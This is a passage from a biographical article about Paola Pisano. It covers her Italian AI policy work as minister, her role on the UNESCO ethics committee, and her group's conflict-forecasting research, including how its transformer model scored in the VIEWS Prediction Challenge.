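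On 17 February 2020, eleven days before the Rome Call, Pisano signed an agreement with the Leonardo Foundation to develop part of this plan. They were to propose a "code of compliance" for AI in the public and private sectors, with the aim of creating a certification system, according to FIRSTonline's *Artificial intelligence, agreement between the Government and the Leonardo Foundation*. PRP Channel reported that the work would focus particularly on the needs of public bodies. The foundation had relevant experience, having held a conference on the ethical and legal status of AI the previous November. But its creator, the aerospace and defence company Leonardo, sells technology to the state. A company's foundation can reasonably advise on such a code, but someone independent of suppliers should decide its contents.

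The other initiative was a national working group on ethical indicators for choosing AI suppliers to the public administration. It came closest to what Pisano had promised at the signing, but her CV appears to be the only public source for it and lists no members, dates or results.

Neither initiative seems to have produced a rule in force. AGID's *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026* opens with a history of Italian AI policy: AGID's own study in 2018, proposals from the economic development ministry in 2020 and a joint programme of three ministries in 2021. The history mentions neither the code nor the indicators. It also shows that the economic development ministry, not Pisano's department, was in charge of the proposals for a national AI strategy while she was in office.

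In February 2025, five years after the Rome Call, AGID's *Bozza di linee guida per l'adozione di Intelligenza Artificiale nella pubblica amministrazione* (2025) was still a draft for public consultation. It includes a section on auditing outside suppliers. Public bodies had already begun AI projects without waiting for the guidelines, and AGID (2025) collected information on 120 such projects. In July 2026 the Community italiana per il governo aperto (2026), a forum of public bodies and civil society groups, was still trying to agree on ethical principles for AI and put them into practice.

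Italy now has binding rules on AI, but they came from the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and a national law, no. 132, added in September 2025. The Dipartimento per gli Affari Regionali (2026) calls Italy the first member state to supplement the Act in this way. Some of Pisano's ideas resemble the Act, which requires checks on high-risk systems before they go on the market. This is weak evidence that her ideas influenced it, because the European Commission was already consulting on such checks in February 2020. Fondazione Leonardo continued to work on AI policy, and its *L'Italia nell'era dell'IA* (2026) lists recommendations, with indicators and the bodies responsible for each.

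### An international forum and a free course

In June 2020 Italy became a founding member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, in which governments and experts work together on responsible AI. Pisano lists this among her achievements and describes the partnership's purpose as developing AI applications. The partnership mainly produced research and advice and, like the Rome Call, could not impose rules on its members.

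She also writes that she developed a free platform to train all citizens in AI. The website she cites is the Italian edition of Elements of AI, an online course that the University of Helsinki and the Finnish company Reaktor launched in 2018. It explains basic ideas such as machine learning to people with no technical background. Her strategy had promised a free course of this kind, and adapting a good existing one was a sensible way to do that. She does not say how many Italians completed it.

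### The fall of the government

Pisano lost her post when Conte's government fell, for reasons that had little to do with her work. In January 2021 former prime minister Matteo Renzi withdrew his small party, Italia Viva, from the coalition, partly over plans for spending EU recovery money. Conte resigned on 26 January. Mario Draghi, former president of the European Central Bank, formed a new government on 13 February and replaced Pisano with Vittorio Colao, a former Vodafone chief executive who had led Conte's committee of experts on restarting the economy in 2020.

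The deadline for using SPID or the identity card came 15 days later, under Colao. On 26 February the Vatican academy marked the Rome Call's first anniversary with Microsoft, IBM and the FAO. In the FAO's announcement (2021), Paglia recalled the Italian minister's signature, but nobody spoke for the government. Colao left office in October 2022, and the next government did not fill the post.

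## Government adviser and AI researcher since 2021

After losing her ministry, Pisano advised two ministers in Draghi's cabinet in 2021 and 2022. Her work for one of them included an early warning system for conflict, which became her main research subject.

### Adviser to two ministries

Pisano advised the foreign minister, Luigi Di Maio, on the digital economy and new technology. Di Maio had wanted her to stand for the European Parliament in 2019. According to her December 2025 CV, at the ministry she wrote a digital strategy, planned a national scheme for building cybersecurity skills, started a unit on misinformation and disinformation, and trained diplomats in AI. She also began the early warning system. Two young data scientists, Luca Macis and Marco Tagliapietra, worked on it with the ministry, Macis for his master's thesis and Tagliapietra as a research fellow in Turin. Both became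 her regular co-authors.

Her other post was at the ministry of public administration, under Renato Brunetta. She was Italy's main delegate to the OECD committee on public governance and its senior representative at the Open Government Partnership, in which governments publicly promise to become more transparent. She does not say how many diplomats she trained or what the disinformation unit did.

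### The UNESCO Recommendation

Pisano also represented Italy on the committee that drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. She now dates this work to 2021 and 2022, but an earlier CV on the University of Turin's website lists only 2021. The earlier CV is more plausible because UNESCO's member states adopted the text in November 2021.

She writes that she concentrated on mass surveillance and social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour and treating them according to the result. She also looked for ways to get governments, civil society groups and social media companies to jointly review recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts and videos each user sees. Pisano wanted the three groups to agree on protocols for checking how these systems work, to avoid harmful effects.

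The adopted text rules out using AI for either of her first two subjects. Its section on recommender systems is more general and calls for governments to make platforms more open about how they select and moderate content, to give users access to a range of viewpoints, and to let them appeal when a platform removes something.

It is hard to credit any of this to one delegate, because many governments negotiated the text and the European Commission had already proposed a ban on social scoring by public authorities in April 2021. Like the Rome Call, the Recommendation is not binding. Pisano has continued to work on it since 2023 as a bureau member of Women4Ethical AI, a UNESCO platform that promotes the Recommendation with a focus on women.

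### Forecasting unrest from the news

For the first version, Macis and Tagliapietra merged two public databases so that each row described one country on one day (*Early Warning System for Conflict Prediction*, conference slides, 2023). For ACLED, people read news reports and record battles, riots and protests, along with any deaths. GDELT uses software that scans news in more than 100 languages, updates every 15 minutes, and sorts events into cooperation and conflict, each either verbal or material.

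They also considered Twitter and Telegram, but wanted sources that were stable, open and frequently updated. The choice was practical, but it also kept private individuals' writing out of the system, which matters because Pisano had argued against mass surveillance.

The two then combined the ACLED figures into a single index of violence, with weights they chose after examining more than 50 wars and conflicts from 2010 to 2022. They counted a day as an "unrest day" if the index was in the top 0.5% of that country's history, which is about two days a year on average. Even peaceful countries therefore have unrest days, and the same warning could mean a riot in one country and a major offensive in another.

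For each day, the system estimates the probability that an unrest day will follow within 90 days. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, which learns how much weight to give each earlier point in a sequence. Users see a colour for each country and a chart of the daily probability.

The results were very uneven across countries, though Macis and Tagliapietra called them excellent. They measured performance mainly by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random day before unrest than to a random normal day. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Across 101 countries, the median was 0.74 and the mean was 0.65. The better half of countries averaged above 0.9, and Macis and Tagliapietra described the other half as hovering around 0.5. But for the overall mean to be 0.65, the other half must have averaged about 0.4 or less, which is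 worse than guessing.

A ministry could still use such a system for the countries where it works, as long as it keeps working there. But each country has so few unrest days that a high score may be partly luck. Pisano now says the system covers 190 countries, nearly twice as many as in these tests.

In 2024 Pisano, Macis, Tagliapietra and Rosa Meo published *Breaking the trend*, an article on a related approach, anomaly detection. Such a model typically learns what is normal and flags departures from it. This suits rare events such as unrest, because the model needs few or no past examples of them. But it can also flag unusual events that aren't dangerous, such as an election or a general strike, and may miss tension that builds slowly enough to look normal.

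### The VIEWS Prediction Challenge

The VIEWS Prediction Challenge was a better test of the group's methods because other people set the task and calculated the scores. VIEWS is a forecasting project run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Thirteen teams took part, with funding from the German foreign ministry.

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) sets out the contest's rules. Its many co-authors include Pisano, her three Turin colleagues and the other teams. Each team had to forecast how many people would die each month in armed conflicts involving a state. Teams could forecast for whole countries or for small squares of a map of Africa and the Middle East. The Turin team entered only the country contest.

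The organisers wanted each month's forecast to be a distribution, a list of possible death tolls with a probability for each, rather than a single number. Suppose one country has a 60% chance of two deaths, another has a 1% chance of 120, and each otherwise has none. Both forecasts average 1.2 deaths, but only the second country may be close to a massacre.

*Predicting Fatalities with Pre-trained Temporal Transformers* (Macis, Tagliapietra and colleagues, 2024) describes the Turin entry, which Pisano co-wrote with them and the statistician Elena Siletti. Its transformer takes in a country's past death tolls and other data about it. A separate connection carries past values directly to the output, so the model can easily continue a simple trend. The output is a negative binomial distribution, a standard choice for counts that are usually low but occasionally very high. The group trained the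 model to assign the highest possible probability to the death tolls that had occurred.

### How the scoring works

The main score was the CRPS, or continuous ranked probability score. If a forecast is a single number, the CRPS is just the size of the error, so a forecast of 10 deaths when 30 people die scores 20. For a distribution, the formula is

CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*.

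Here *y* is the real death toll, and *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of *x* deaths or fewer. The term 1{*x* ≥ *y*} is 0 when *x* is below *y* and 1 otherwise, as a perfect forecast would be. The score adds up the squared gaps between *F*(*x*) and this term. Lower scores are better, and a forecast scores worst when it puts a lot of probability far from the real death toll.

Hegre and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasts. A confident one gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101. If nobody dies, it scores 0.1² × 101 = 1.01. If 101 people die, it scores 0.9² × 101 = 81.81. A cautious forecast, with a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120, scores 30 in both cases. If the two outcomes are equally common, the cautious forecast has the better (lower) average score, 30 compared with 41.41.

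In reality, 87% of the monthly country figures are zero. If 101 deaths occurred in each of the other 13%, the confident forecast would average about 11.5 and win easily. A good model therefore has to give a high probability of zero deaths in peaceful countries while still allowing for disaster in the others.

### Turin's model against the previous year

The hardest benchmark to beat was very simple. It takes a country's monthly death tolls from the last 12 months for which data are available and treats each as equally likely to recur. The organisers added it after the contest had begun, so they did not use it as a formal standard, but it is a useful check on whether a complicated model is worth the trouble. These are the CRPS results for the six test years:

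| Year | Turin transformer | Last 12 months |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 12.17 | 14.48 |
| 2019 | 10.45 | 9.15 |
| 2020 | 23.76 | 21.34 |
| 2021 | 76.88 | 76.85 |
| 2022 | 119.05 | 124.00 |
| 2023 | 51.11 | 50.36 |
| Mean | 48.90 | 49.36 |

The Turin model beat the benchmark on average, by less than 1%. Macis and colleagues give the benchmark's mean as 49.03, but their own yearly figures average 49.36, which is also the organisers' figure. This error made their lead look smaller than it was. A forecast of no deaths anywhere in any month scored 56.84, so both methods did better than that, though not by a huge margin.

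The benchmark won four of the six years, though only narrowly in 2021. Turin's lead depends on 2022, when the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine killed enormous numbers of people. Without that year, the benchmark would be ahead, by 34.43 to 34.88. A result that depends on one year, and perhaps on two wars, is weak evidence that the model would win again, although one could argue that 2022 is exactly the sort of year in which a warning system should do well.

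The model did clearly worse on a second measure, the ignorance score, which depends on how much probability a forecast gave to the range (zero deaths, one to two, three to five, and so on) in which the real number fell. Turin averaged 0.96 and the benchmark 0.65, where lower is again better, and the benchmark scored better every year. This is a little surprising, because the group had trained the model on a closely related measure. Perhaps a negative binomial distribution fits badly in countries where the death toll is almost always zero. On a third measure, which rewards narrow ranges that still contain the real number, Turin averaged slightly better, with 861 to the benchmark's 874.

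Macis and colleagues concluded that their model showed "superior probabilistic forecasting" overall. That overstates the results, since the model was only slightly better on two measures and clearly worse on the third. They also wrote that they had not optimised the model, so a later version may do better.

Other teams also found the problem hard. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Munich team's entry, notes that past violence is often the only detailed and frequently changing information available. As a result, current systems are much better at finding dangerous places than at predicting when fighting will break out. This helps to explain why repeating the previous year's figures works so well.

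But Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) note in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, a preprint of the contest article, that a similar entry based on repetition cannot by definition predict a change in trend. Diplomats already know that a country at war will probably still be at war next month. A complicated model would be most useful if it could predict new wars, and average scores do not show whether Turin's could.

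Another weakness of the test years was that the teams could already look up what had happened. The organisers therefore also asked for forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025, which the teams submitted before that period began. In February 2025 PRIO reported that the 12-month benchmark was leading the country contest, with a model by David Randahl and Johan Vegelius and another by Patrick Brandt close behind. PRIO did not mention Turin among the leaders. The organisers planned a full evaluation for autumn 2025, but it is not clear where the Turin model finished.

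### Explaining a forecast

An early warning is much more useful if an analyst can see the reason for it. If a country's estimated risk doubles overnight, the cause might be an attack on a barracks or a burst of repetitive news stories, and only the attack would call for action. The 2023 slides listed explainability as a future improvement. Pisano then led a project on integrated gradients, a method for working out how much each input contributed to a neural network's output.

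The method starts with a baseline, such as a quiet month, and moves from there to the real data in small steps. At every step it measures how much the forecast would change if one input changed slightly. It then averages these sensitivities and multiplies by how far the input moved in total. For input *i*, with real value *xᵢ* and baseline value *bᵢ*, the contribution is

(*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + *α*(*x* − *b*))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*,

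where *f* is the model and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real data.

The contributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between the two forecasts. Suppose the model forecasts 10 deaths for the quiet month and 50 for the real one. To explain the extra 40, the method might add 30 for recent battles and 15 for hostile news coverage, and subtract 5 because peace talks have begun.

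The explanation depends on the baseline, and there is no single correct choice. Using a quiet month in Norway as the baseline would produce a different explanation from using a quiet month in Somalia. The method also shows only what influenced the model's forecast. Hostile coverage can raise the forecast without causing any violence.

The Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab funded the project. In her December 2025 CV, Pisano describes the resulting white paper as a way to implement the Rome Call. The relevant principle is presumably transparency. The paper is a more concrete response to the Call than the code and supplier indicators she had planned as minister, because it gives developers a procedure they can apply. But it mainly helps people who can read a list of inputs and weights. Someone who might lose investment or aid because of a forecast about their country would need a different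 kind of explanation and a way to challenge the forecast.

### Deeplomacy and the system's users

According to her profile at the Network Science Institute, Pisano also co-founded Deeplomacy, a start-up that monitors and forecasts conflict and violence.

Pisano names three organisations that test or use her group's system. The foreign ministry is testing it to predict unrest. The NATO Defense College Foundation is using it to study links between rare earths, wars and the supply of advanced technology. The foundation is a non-profit think tank in Rome, so its use of the system does not mean that NATO has adopted it. The bank Intesa Sanpaolo is linking the forecasts to its own activities, and has also worked with her on AI transparency. Pisano also mentions collaborating with peace researchers at Uppsala University.

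These claims all come from Pisano, and none includes a result, such as a warning that led a user to act. She lists the users under her university research without mentioning Deeplomacy there, so they may not be the start-up's customers. If the company sells forecasts from the same models, she will have a financial interest in how well they appear to work. That makes contests like VIEWS more valuable, since the organisers score everyone the same way.

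### Laboratories, boards and the press

At the University of Turin, Pisano teaches innovation management and a master's course on governance and disruptive technologies. Since 2024 she has directed a laboratory for big data and AI, with support from the university, TIM, Oracle and Google. The laboratory works on health care, education, cultural heritage and public administration, and does basic research on generative AI. According to her Network Science Institute profile, she also directs HighEst Lab, a network of AI laboratories, and advises EurX.AI, a programme that helps researchers turn their work into businesses.

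Her other research is closer to her earlier career. She led an evaluation for the culture ministry of the national strategy for digitising Italy's heritage. She also sits on the board of the Digital Library, the ministry body in charge of the digitisation, which gave her a stake in the policy she was evaluating. She has also worked on robots in logistics and on 5G for motor racing. Since 2024 she has chaired the advisory board on AI and the humanities at the Italian foundation of Randstad, a recruitment company.

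Pisano writes for the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* and the foreign affairs magazine *EastWest*, among others, and has contributed to a technology programme on Radio Radicale since 2022. She also speaks at events for companies, including TIM and Oracle, which support her laboratory.

Zazoom's *Nautica Pisano UniTorino* (2026), a short news summary from 2 October, probably reports her recent views on AI in business. It gives no first name and describes the speaker as an expert on the boating industry, but the university and the subject both fit her. The speaker argued that companies should use AI to transform themselves, and that many mistakenly treat it as simple automation and think only about cutting costs. Pisano made much the same argument about 3D printing a decade earlier.
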